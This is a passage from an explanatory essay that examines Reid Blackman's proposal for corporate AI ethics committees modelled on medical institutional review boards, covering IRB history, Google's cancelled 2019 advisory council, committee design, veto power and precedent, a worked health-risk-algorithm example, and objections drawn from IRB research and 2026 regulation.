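# Reid Blackman's proposal for AI ethics committees in companies

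## Medical review boards and early company AI boards, to 2020

An AI ethics committee is a group inside a company that reviews its AI projects for ethical risks, such as discrimination or invasion of privacy. Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor, has argued since 2021 that any company using AI needs one. He says medicine already has a model for such a committee in the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on human subjects before it begins.

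Blackman's website lists him as founder and CEO of Virtue and author of *Ethical Machines* (2022) and several articles for Harvard Business Review. In an interview with the software company SAP, which called Virtue a "digital ethical risk consultancy", he described the ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal risks of AI as "bottom-line concerns". He sells advice on the kind of programme he recommends, which doesn't make him wrong but is a good reason to look closely at the medical boards he uses as a model.

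### The scandals behind the IRB

Before review boards existed, physicians who experimented on patients answered mostly to themselves. Sara Jordan (2019) traces how that changed in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*. After the Second World War, the crimes Nazi and Japanese officials committed in the name of research led to the Nuremberg Code, which made the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of medical experiments in which researchers had put patients at undue risk, mostly without telling them.

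The Tuskegee study did the most to turn principle into American law. For 40 years, researchers from the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in Black men in Alabama without treating it. No outsider evaluated the study, and the men had no safeguards or compensation. Congress responded by passing the National Research Act of 1974. The act created a national commission to develop principles for research on people, and it required institutions that wanted federal health research money to have review boards.

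The commission's Belmont Report, dated 18 April 1979, set out three principles. Respect for persons is the basis for informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks down and weighing them against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research, and it forbids researchers to pick subjects merely because they are poor, imprisoned or easy to pressure. These principles were not enforceable on their own, but in 1991 the Common Rule set enforceable rules shared by federal agencies. By Jordan's count, it covered research sponsored by 18 agencies and departments. By September 2019 there were 11,913 registered IRBs.

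### One study, from submission to yearly review

The current Common Rule, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific ones. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it. The same person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider, and a lawful board of five may contain four insiders.

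Suppose a university hospital has a federal grant to test a new asthma drug on 200 adults. The lead investigator writes a protocol, which sets out the study's purpose, the reason for choosing these subjects, the procedures, the consent forms and the plans for keeping data confidential. The first decision is how much scrutiny the protocol needs. Some low-risk work, such as taste tests of wholesome food and many anonymous surveys, is exempt. The chair or one experienced member can approve certain other minimal-risk studies, but only the full board can reject them. The asthma study goes to the full board because it tests an experimental drug.

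The board meets with a majority of its members present, including a non-scientist. A member who works on the trial may answer questions but takes no other part. The board can invite a lung specialist to advise but not vote. Members then apply fixed criteria. They ask whether the investigator has minimised the risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. They check that the choice of subjects is fair and that each subject will give informed consent. Where appropriate, they also review safety monitoring and privacy.

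A medical review board should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from research, such as its effects on public policy, among the risks. That limit is sensible for a drug trial, but it would be odd to copy it for AI, because many of the harms people worry about come from using a system long after any experiment is over.

A study needs approval from a majority of the members present. The board can require changes before approving it. For example, if the consent form doesn't mention the chance of a severe reaction until page nine, the members can insist on a new form, because the rule requires consent to begin with the key information a person needs to decide. The board can also reject the study, but it must then give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond in person or in writing.

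The rule guarantees researchers only a chance to respond, and their response goes back to the same board. Hospital officials may not approve research without the board's approval, though they may turn down research it has approved. For federally supported research that needs certification, the US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018) also bars work from starting until the funding agency has received the institution's certificate of IRB approval.

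The board continues to oversee the trial after it begins. If the investigator wants to raise the dose, the board must approve the change first, unless it is needed to remove an immediate hazard to the subjects. The board reviews the trial at least once a year, more often if the risk warrants it, and may send someone to observe the research or how staff obtain consent. If subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, the board can suspend or end its approval. If it does, it must promptly report its reasons to the investigator, the hospital and the head of the funding agency. The yearly reviews normally stop when only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. The institution keeps minutes that include the vote count and the reasons for any changes or rejection.

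An IRB's strong veto depends on federal law. The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and HHS defines research as systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that spends its own money on a model to rank its job applicants will usually meet neither condition. If it sets up a committee on the IRB pattern, as Blackman proposes, the executives whose projects the committee reviews grant its veto and can revoke it.

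### What people wanted, and what Google tried

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, oversaw an online poll of 2,000 adult internet users in the United States between 19 and 21 August 2018. It included a question on whether companies should have an AI review board that regularly addresses corporate ethical decisions. According to *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare*, 45% answered "definitely yes" and 22% "possibly yes", a total of 67%. Another 14% leaned against and 19% had no answer.

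West gave the lower figure of 66% in a later paper for the Brookings Institution, and that is the figure later writers used. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) cited a "recent" survey in which about 66% of people wanted every company to have a board. The survey was three and a half years old by then, and its question used the word "companies", not "every company".

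The poll answers probably don't mean much. All six safeguards won majorities, from 54% for hiring ethicists to 67% for a code of ethics, and half of the respondents could not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. That looks like general goodwill towards safeguards. It is weak evidence that people had thought about review boards in particular, let alone what powers such boards should have. Google Surveys donated the polling platform, though the Brookings Institution states that the donation had no influence on the questions or findings.

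West recommended internal boards, with a cross-section of the firm's stakeholders, to look at product lines and government contracts. Google instead chose a board of outside advisers. It had published AI principles in 2018 after, according to Time, an employee revolt forced it to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract. On 26 March 2019, Kent Walker (2019) announced eight advisers in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They would consider hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, the drone company CEO Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James,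 president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Four days after Google announced the council, Acquisti said he had declined the invitation, and the next day Google staff launched a petition, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). They wanted James removed over her views on transgender people, among other things. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Gibbens's seat also reopened the quarrel over military uses of Google's AI, according to a Vox report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google added a note to Walker's announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and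 that the company was ending it.

MIT Technology Review then asked experts what had gone wrong. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a group needs the authority to say no to projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted published selection criteria and defined responsibilities, because without them the public can't tell a working board from a rubber stamp. Irina Raicu, who ran the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of products that engineers revise constantly. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, objected that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a law council with a single lawyer. Candelon and colleagues, who were consultants and a business school professor, wrote that Google expected the members to work unpaid and had not made clear which projects they would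 monitor, to whom they would report or which executives would act on their advice.

Most of these are reasons to think the council would have achieved little had it survived, but they are less convincing as explanations of why it ended. The fight over James's appointment ended it in the month its first meeting was due, so its lack of a veto never mattered. A veto might well have made the fight worse, since people have more reason to fight over a seat with real power. The vagueness probably did some damage, though, because staff who didn't know how Google had picked the members or what they would do had little to judge the council by except the names.

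The medical rules would have given the council written procedures, a defined set of projects to review and the power to reject them, but they would not have settled the argument over James. She met two of the membership requirements because she was unaffiliated with Google and not a scientist. However, the Common Rule also asks for members whose diversity and sensitivity to community attitudes promote respect for the board's advice. The petitioners could have cited that clause against her, and someone at Google would still have had to decide whether she belonged on the council.

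Adam Greenfield, a technology writer, was more pessimistic. He told MIT Technology Review that he could not imagine any advice from such a panel, whoever sat on it, standing in the way of what the market demands. If he is right, better procedures won't make a company board effective.

### Two designs from late 2019

Jordan, a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, published her design that October. She complained that others had called for AI review boards without working out how to build one. She preferred the institutional biosafety committee to the IRB as a model. These committees review work with recombinant DNA, and she favored them because they deal with very uncertain science and match the level of scrutiny to the level of risk.

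Her committee would have at least seven human members, with expertise in designing and programming AI, and at least one would come from outside the institution. Another member would speak "for" the AI as its capabilities grew. Projects would fall into four risk groups. The lowest includes a game that predicts how its players will perform. The second includes autocorrect and diagnostic software that erodes doctors' own skill, the third includes machines that imprint on people emotionally, and the fourth includes self-replicating superintelligence. The local committee would have to approve a proof-of-concept test in the second group before it began. A plan to deploy a system without a reliable off switch would also go to a federal committee, which only Congress could create.

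Jordan also wanted a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials. She answered the objection that this would expose trade secrets by saying that drug companies already register their trials and keep their proprietary interests. She warned that review boards without enforcement authority, adequate resources or a proper route of appeal frustrate investigators, some of whom go around them.

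It is a careful institutional design, but it is aimed at research, and most companies that use AI don't do research in her sense. Her examples are robots, vehicles and learning algorithms in laboratories. None is a model that screens job applicants or sets loan terms. It would also require no review for buying a commercial AI system to study or teach with.

The other design was for ordinary companies. In August 2019 the consulting firm Accenture and Northeastern University's Ethics Institute released a guide to building ethics committees for data and AI, covering their composition, powers and procedures, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019). Steven Tiell, who ran responsible innovation at Accenture Labs, said in Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map* that clients across many industries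 kept raising the issue. He too worked for a firm that advised the companies he was addressing.

Tiell (2019) argued for AI ethics committees in *Create an Ethics Committee to Keep Your AI Initiative in Check*, published in Harvard Business Review that November, less than two years before Blackman made his own case there. Tiell's argument depends on the difference between bias, which he treats as a feature of a statistical model, and fairness, which is a judgment against a community's values. A hiring model trained on records that include few women will pick up biases against women. To correct them, data scientists may have to introduce a bias deliberately, for instance by rebalancing the records or adding synthetic ones. Tiell wrote that in many cases a system cannot be both unbiased and fair. Somebody then has to decide what fairness requires, and data scientists are not trained to make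 that decision.

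## The 2021 and 2022 proposal: members, jurisdiction and veto

Like Tiell, Blackman starts by asking who in a company should decide what fairness requires. He gave his answer on 1 April 2021 in a Harvard Business Review article, "If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board". The engineering association IEEE set out the design three weeks later in a summary, *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*. Blackman explained the reasoning in later interviews.

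He returned to the subject in the magazine's July–August 2022 issue with "Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee". The committee's name had changed, but Segalla and Rouziès (2023), in *The Ethics of Managing People's Data*, still recommended the article as an overview of how to set up an "IRB-type process", and wrote that their experience confirmed most of its main points. Blackman doesn't seem to care much about the name. He accepted "ethics committee", "IRB" or "risk board" in a 2022 interview with MOSTLY AI, *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy*, provided the right people had enough power to reduce the risks.

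### Why values and software don't settle it

Companies that worry about AI ethics often begin by writing down their values. In a 2023 interview, Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, Blackman called most of these statements "useless". A company may declare that it is for fairness, for example, but the Ku Klux Klan would endorse that too. Because the statements are vague, some managers find that theirs doesn't guide them and wrongly conclude that ethics itself is too vague to apply.

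Blackman's remedy is to attach each value to things the company will always or never do. "We value privacy" becomes a promise never to sell customer data to a third party, which somebody can check. Five values with five such rules each give a company 25 rules to put in place. Blackman told MOSTLY AI that his clients always draft some rules that the team disagrees on, perhaps because the answer depends on who the business partner is. They can set those aside while they finish the statement, but one will eventually come up in a real project.

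Blackman accepts that software can help. In Advarra's *AI in Clinical Research* (2022), he told Luke Gelinas, who chairs an IRB, that tools exist for reducing bias, explaining a model's outputs and keeping data anonymous. But researchers have proposed more than two dozen numerical measures of fairness, and no system can score well on all of them at once.

For example, suppose a tool flags defendants it predicts will reoffend. In one group of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 do. The tool has the same error rates in both groups. It catches 80% of the reoffenders and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. In the first group it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. In the second it flags 32, 16 of them correctly. So a flag is correct 80% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. The developer could make flags equally reliable, but as long as the tool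 is imperfect and the groups reoffend at different rates, their error rates would then differ.

Blackman's example was COMPAS, the risk-scoring software that ProPublica investigated in 2016. Someone who is tough on crime will mainly want to avoid rating dangerous people as low-risk, while Blackman gives more weight to protecting the innocent. He recognises that this choice is an ethical judgment, and he objects that data scientists are already making such judgments without training.

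Ordinary engineering choices can involve the same kind of judgment. If a lender rejects mortgage applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 30%, moving that cut-off will change how different groups fare. In Blackman's example, a transplant programme that gives lungs to the patients who would gain the most years of life will favour white patients, even if every record is accurate, because they live longer on average.

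Blackman also doesn't expect regulators to settle these questions in advance. After Tuskegee, he told MOSTLY AI, the United States adopted rules for medical research but still needed boards to review each study because the risks varied so much. Since that one field needs case-by-case review, he is "phenomenally skeptical" that AI in finance, retail and space exploration can do without it. This is a good argument for case-by-case review, but it doesn't show that the company should do the reviewing. When the interviewer suggested sending the most sensitive cases to a regulator or certification body, Blackman agreed that this would be ideal.

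### Who sits on the committee

In IEEE's account, the committee has five kinds of members. Engineers and product designers explain the technology and how it could affect users. Lawyers and security officers know the laws, regulations and privacy standards. At least one member is an ethicist. The subject experts depend on the product, so a hospital tool would need a doctor. At least one member has no affiliation with the company, which should make the committee's decisions more objective. No seat is reserved for the people the system will evaluate, though a company could give one of them the outside seat.

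The technical members also keep the others realistic. In an interview about his book *Ethical Machines* on The Responsible Business Podcast, Blackman imagined a committee telling a team to correct a bias by creating synthetic data. Somebody has to be able to say that the company lacks the time and resources to do so.

Blackman preferred an internal board with some outside members to a wholly external one. He said external boards can be very good at spotting risks but will almost never have the final say, because a company also has to balance its legal and business risks. They also see few cases. He guessed that Facebook's outside board handled about a dozen a year, out of an unknown but enormous number of company decisions.

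The ethicist is the least familiar member of the committee, and Blackman has explained the role several times. He mostly means someone with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised in ethics. He compares this person to a lawyer. A good lawyer spots legal risks faster than other people and explains what each choice would expose the client to, and then the client decides. An ethicist does the same for ethical risks and is not, he told Pondering AI, a "moral priest" who announces what is right. Blackman would leave moral theories out of this work. Two colleagues can agree that discrimination is wrong and work to prevent it, even if one reasons from Aristotle and the other from Kant.

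Blackman admits that recommending ethicists sounds self-serving. He also warns that a company which hires one and does nothing else is heading for disaster. One weakness of the comparison with lawyers is that a client can check legal advice against statutes and court rulings, but no court will rule on whether a company's ethicist was right.

### Whether disagreement makes ethics subjective

Blackman says many executives doubt that ethical questions have right answers, usually because people disagree about them. He compares this disagreement to that of a jury that can't agree whether the butler committed the crime. The evidence is thin and both sides have sensible reasons, but the butler either did it or didn't, so some reasonable jurors are wrong. Another common objection is that science can settle facts about the world but not ethics. Blackman responds by asking for scientific proof that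 we should believe only what science can verify.

These replies answer bad arguments well, but they don't prove that there are moral truths. The jurors all agree that there is a fact about the butler, while a sceptic denies that there is one about fairness. A company committee can probably do its work without resolving this. Blackman allows companies to hold different standards within reasonable limits, and he considers both Patagonia and Hobby Lobby to be within them, although he places the two at opposite ends of American politics. The committee mostly has to reason carefully from its own company's standards, and people with different views about the nature of ethics can do that together.

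Committee members may still disagree about the case they are reviewing. Andrei Rogobete of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets & Ethics reviewed *Ethical Machines* and expected some readers to doubt that looking for wrongs would clarify a firm's position when its staff disagree about what is acceptable.

Members can even disagree because each is doing the job properly. In an example Blackman gave SAP, a bank builds a model to decide mortgage applications, compares approvals across different populations and finds the pattern unfair. To correct the model, the bank would have to use categories such as race or gender, which anti-discrimination law forbids in these decisions. It risks an investigation for using those categories if it makes the model fairer, or for discriminating by accident if it leaves the model alone.

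An ethicist might argue for the correction and a lawyer against it, and neither would be mistaken. A data scientist might suggest a solution, for instance building several models that ignore race and choosing the one with the smallest differences between groups, though the lawyer would have to approve that too. Blackman says the bank must obey the law even if it is out of date, but the committee can still consider whether the bank should automate the decision at all.

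### Which projects, and when

According to IEEE's summary, companies should consult the committee as early as possible, preferably before research or product development begins. Changing a project is easier and cheaper before the work starts, and a company that waits could spend a year on a product that turns out to be a major ethical risk.

A committee that reviews a model before it is built has no results to examine. It can ask what a lender's model will predict and from what data, but it can't see who gets turned down. Blackman's example when he explained the fairness problem to Advarra was a system that had already approved or rejected 10,000 applicants for health insurance. He told The Responsible Business Podcast that some products need to go to the committee "at certain points in their lifecycle", which suggests more than one review. Studies that need approval from a full medical board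 usually go back to it at least once a year, and a company that copied only the first review would lose the protection of those later reviews.

Blackman wants the committee to review only some projects. It would have to review a product that affects access to health care, jobs, housing or credit, but not a model that predicts when screws will arrive at a toy factory. Segalla and Rouziès are stricter and would send every new project that uses data about people to the board.

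A committee is most likely to miss the projects a company buys, and would never see them if it reviewed only what the company develops. A personnel department, for example, may buy software that ranks job applicants without knowing what to ask the seller about bias. One of Blackman's clients had drafted a policy that made each model's owner responsible for its ethical risks. The draft required owners for bought models too, but it gave purchasing staff no way to recognise machine learning in a product and didn't specify who should then assess it.

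### Who has the last word

IEEE's summary describes medical boards as having ultimate authority. This is nearly right, because a rejected investigator can respond to the board but can't appeal to anyone above it. A company has to decide whether its committee will have that much power or whether product teams can appeal its decisions. According to the summary, a committee with more authority is likely to reduce risk more effectively.

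Blackman explained on The Responsible Business Podcast why the committee's veto should be final. If the committee rejects a product and the product's owner appeals to a senior executive, that executive may have a personal reason to overrule the committee, such as a bonus or promotion that depends on the launch. A final veto prevents this. Blackman acknowledged that committees can be oversensitive and block products whose financial upside was worth the risk. He doesn't recommend letting executives overrule them, but he said that from a business perspective it's "not a crazy thing to think".

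Blackman's example of a case where overruling the committee might be defensible is an advertising system that decides who sees houses for sale and who sees houses for rent, a choice that could follow racial lines. The example is odd because, a few minutes earlier in the same conversation, he had listed shelter among the basic goods that call for binding review. If Blackman himself treats housing both ways, a committee and a sales director will disagree about whether its review should be binding.

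A veto also doesn't protect members from pressure before they vote. Blackman told MOSTLY AI that staff will ignore an ethics policy unless it affects their pay and promotion. He cited Wells Fargo, which rewarded employees for the number of accounts they opened, leading some to create phony ones. Insiders on an ethics committee also have careers to consider. An engineer who votes against a vice-president's favourite product may be working for that vice-president next year. The design guarantees only one outside member, who is in the best position to resist this pressure.

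### Deciding like cases alike

A committee with this much power will quickly lose respect if it treats similar projects differently. According to IEEE's summary, agreeing on values is easier than stopping people from twisting them later. The proposal relies on precedent to prevent this. If the committee has turned down a contract with one country because of how its government works, it should apply the same reasoning to similar contracts in future. When a case has no precedent, members can invent scenarios and work out how their principles apply to those.

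Blackman calls the resulting collection of decided cases "ethical case law", and compares its use to how the US Supreme Court reasons from earlier rulings. Committee members ask whether a new case is similar enough to an old one to deserve the same decision. He would start the collection with the disagreements left over from writing the values statement. Senior leaders would discuss each one, decide it and write it up. Invented cases also have the advantage that nobody's bonus depends on how they are decided.

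IEEE's summary presents following precedent as normal practice on medical boards, but the Common Rule doesn't require a board to follow its own past decisions. This part of the design would therefore hold companies to a stricter standard than the law sets for hospitals. A bad first decision could also become the model for later ones.

### An illustration: a health-risk score before the committee

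The algorithm and figures in this illustration are real, but the committee is fictional. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Science, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015.

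The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

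This happened because the software predicted health care costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, the health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Blackman has used this case more than once, naming Optum as the company behind the software. He told Advarra that Black patients spent less because they lacked money and insurance. A lack of insurance can't explain the difference, since every patient in the main sample had commercial cover or Medicare.

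Suppose the developer has a committee like the one Blackman proposes and consults it before building anything. The engineer explains that the model will predict costs, which are easy to get from insurance claims. The doctor asks which sick people cost little, perhaps thinking of patients who miss routine care and end up in the emergency room. That worry is consistent with the hospital's figures, which show that Black patients made fewer outpatient visits a year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19).

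The ethicist asks what the programme is for. Cost is a sensible thing to predict if the aim is to save money, but it's a poor substitute for illness if the aim is to help the sickest patients. The lawyer asks whether the company may use data on race to test the model. The outsider, who might come from a patients' group, asks how people would find out that the software had passed them over. A developer could also bring the committee a standard list of questions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the one that matters most here, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

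The committee could then order the engineers to predict illness directly, for example by counting active chronic conditions, and to return with test results before launch. This would avoid the bank's dilemma over mortgages. The company would need data on race to test the model but not to calculate anyone's score, so the lawyer and the ethicist could probably both support the change. It also seems to work. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate.

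These questions are easy to think of now that the study exists. A committee that hadn't read it might have asked for some obvious checks and found the results reassuring, as the hospital's own figures show.

| Check | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients in the study | 88% | 12% |
| Share of patients in the programme | 82% | 18% |
| Average risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
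| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with 1.90 active illnesses on average against 1.20, but their average scores were only slightly higher. They also made up a larger share of the programme than of the patient population, so comparing scores or shares alone wouldn't have revealed the bias. A test of accuracy wouldn't have revealed it either, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out.

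To find the problem, someone has to link the scores to medical records and compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. The committee can't do this by discussion alone, so it has to order an audit and choose the right measure for it. The audit needn't be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, and reported that these were enough to pick the least biased target from chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs.

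A committee at the hospital that buys the software would have a harder time. Large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, and outsiders can rarely see the training data or what a model is trained to predict. The researchers had the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. The hospital would already have its own patients' records, but it would need to make access to the rest a condition of the purchase, because it would have much less leverage after signing.

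## Objections and company experience, 2021 to 2026

A committee that spots the flaw in a risk score still needs the authority to stop the product. In *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment*, Jordan (2021) doubted that AI review boards would have that authority. She wrote that people who call for such boards borrow the idea from medicine without the "regulatory or even normative authority" that makes medical boards effective. In her view, they are hoping that the law will eventually support AI boards.

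### Authority without a law behind it

By law, an institution that ignores its IRB can lose research funding or the chance to have its product approved for sale, whereas a company may lose nothing by ignoring its own AI ethics committee. Between 1998 and 2002, the US health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities for failing to follow proper IRB practices, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants researchers to be free to choose their own board. Drug companies that pay for their own trials also need a board's approval if they want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the product.

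China has partly closed this gap. In April 2026, ten government bodies issued trial measures telling companies, universities and hospitals whose AI research or development carries ethical risks to set up an ethics committee with experts in AI, ethics and law. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the measures. Project leaders must apply to the committee, which normally has 30 days to approve the project, demand changes or reject it. The committee can later suspend or end a project, and it must usually check approved ones at least once a year. For the riskiest projects, government-organised experts also review the committee's opinion.

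The measures still differ from Blackman's proposal. They are aimed mainly at people who develop AI, so they probably do not cover a shop that buys a finished hiring tool, though their scope includes undefined "other activities". A company without a committee can send its projects to an outside service centre. The measures have no penalties of their own, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes, so officials would have to punish violations under other laws.

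Legal backing also lets the state decide what the committee is for. The introduction to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a Georgetown University translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as a check that AI won't endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". South Korea's law, by contrast, doesn't generally require a dedicated AI committee, but companies may set one up, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

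If no law requires a company to follow its ethics board's decisions, a contract can partly fill the gap. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, explain that a company can set up its board as a separate legal entity and agree to be bound by its decisions. If the company breaks the agreement, it may have to pay for the breach, but the board still can't force it to obey. They think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to give an internal board the same legal force. Blackman prefers an internal board, so the final veto he recommends depends on management keeping its promise to respect it.

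### How well IRBs work

The medical comparison also assumes that IRBs do their job well, and the US government doesn't know whether they do. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report from Congress's audit office, found that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 US-based boards had not assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. The agencies' inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. One agency aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections a year of all kinds. The agencies have since held public meetings on how to measure effectiveness, but they had not adopted a new method when GAO closed its recommendation.

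A fair test of whether institutional review boards (IRBs) work would be hard to design. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that it would need a comparison group exposed to research that no board had reviewed. Researchers also know that a board will read their plans, so some of the worst ideas may never reach one. The lack of proof that IRBs work is therefore not good evidence that they fail.

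There is better evidence about what happens in review board meetings. Lidz and colleagues studied 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews, but in half they skipped the required comparison of the study's risks with its benefits.

Researchers complain most about delay, and the figures depend heavily on when counting begins. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study through 14 IRBs. Approval took 14 days on average, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit their applications. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, blames IRBs for deaths that faster research would have prevented. He cites a median of 216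 days from a study's kickoff call to a central board's approval, which probably includes much preparation. His stronger evidence is a project that cut the boards' turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, which suggests that much of the wait was avoidable. IFP found a study of stored biological samples that took two and a half years to approve. Its investigators had to use a university "IRB writer" and waited six months for a first draft.

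Boards also disagree with each other. IFP cites a review of 52 studies that found wide differences in boards' speed and judgment, even when they reviewed the same protocol. Laura Stark, who observed IRB meetings for her book *Behind Closed Doors*, gave 18 boards a hypothetical plan to test whether employers screen former convicts differently by race. She told Inside Higher Ed that their responses were "very different" because members reason from the cases their own board has handled.

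IRBs do use precedent, as IEEE's summary of Blackman's proposal says, but mostly from memory. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Managing What You Can’t Measure* that boards have little access to their own earlier decisions and that their minutes often contain only what the regulations require. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021) write in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* that some boards consult past decisions informally, but that no structured system of precedent has caught on. The researchers tried to build a tool for summarising decisions and found it harder than they expected. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes one exception, a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook, a hospital.

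To build Blackman's "ethical case law," a company would thus have to do something few hospitals have managed. A company has the advantage of starting with an empty archive and a single committee, but someone would still need to write up each decision and its reasons well enough for a member who joins three years later to use them.

Medical boards can also be too close to the people they review. IFP cites the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. The lead investigator had a large financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, the university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy, and most of the people overseeing the work were its own faculty. Insiders on a company's AI committee are in much the same position, since they review their own employer's work.

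IFP would rely more on independent IRBs, which review studies for a fee and don't answer to the investigator's employer. By GAO's figures, their share of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. But these boards have a financial reason to please the clients who pay for their reviews. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), a press release from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, argued that private equity's purchases of IRBs had made conflicts of interest worse. A company that uses an external AI ethics committee has the same problem if it pays the members.

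The best reply to the complaint about bureaucracy is that a company needn't copy the bureaucracy of IRBs. Much of it grew out of the funding suspensions around 2000, when federal inspectors looked for undocumented steps and universities hired compliance staff to make sure every step was documented. A company committee has no such inspectors, so it can be quicker and less formal than an IRB, but only because it lacks the legal backing that Jordan considers essential.

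Segalla and Rouziès suggest a lighter design. Their board has four to seven members, including a compliance specialist, a data scientist, an executive who knows the business area and at least one senior professional with suitable academic credentials. The full board needn't meet for every project. Their example is the London School of Economics, where one board member can handle a simple project in less than a week with an online questionnaire. This would remove most of the delay. But it makes the first sorting decision very important, because a health score that predicts costs could look simple on a questionnaire.

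### Harm that comes after the research

IRBs protect the people researchers study, but a hiring model can harm thousands of people who never took part in a study. Segalla and Rouziès use a composite case from their own research to show how awkward the medical approach can be. A recruitment firm wanted to know whether employers on its platform discriminated against applicants. A business school professor proposed sending them thousands of fake applications that varied the candidate's race and gender. The school's IRB rejected the plan because it would deceive the employers and use their time without their consent.

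Segalla and Rouziès conclude that good intentions don't make data collection ethical. That may be right, but the board was protecting the employers, who were the study's subjects. The job applicants, who stood to gain most from the results, weren't subjects. An AI committee that reasoned the same way could protect the wrong people.

An AI ethics committee modeled on an IRB doesn't have to adopt the IRB's narrower scope. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company board could work like an IRB but consider safety and ethics in general, including how people might misuse a product after its release. The board could require a staged release, with the company releasing a smaller model first and a larger one only if it sees no serious misuse. The Chinese measures require applicants to describe a system's expected uses and users and assess the risks of those uses.

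Researchers and ethics committee members at the University of Oxford discussed a similar problem at a workshop in March 2024. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report in *Ethics Review of AI research* that the participants broadly agreed that the existing principles of research ethics still apply to AI. They worried more about how quickly AI changes, since the best technique for a study can change between approval and the start of work. They suggested periodic reviews and a list of experts for committees to consult. Some also warned against reviewing a project more strictly just because it involves AI.

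These changes would make the medical model fit AI better, but they would leave the committee with a harder job than an IRB has. Much of an IRB's attention goes to consent, which does little for a job applicant who can't realistically refuse the employer's software. The committee has to weigh risks and benefits for people it will never meet, a step that half of the reviews in the hospital study left out.

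### When the right decision costs a fortune

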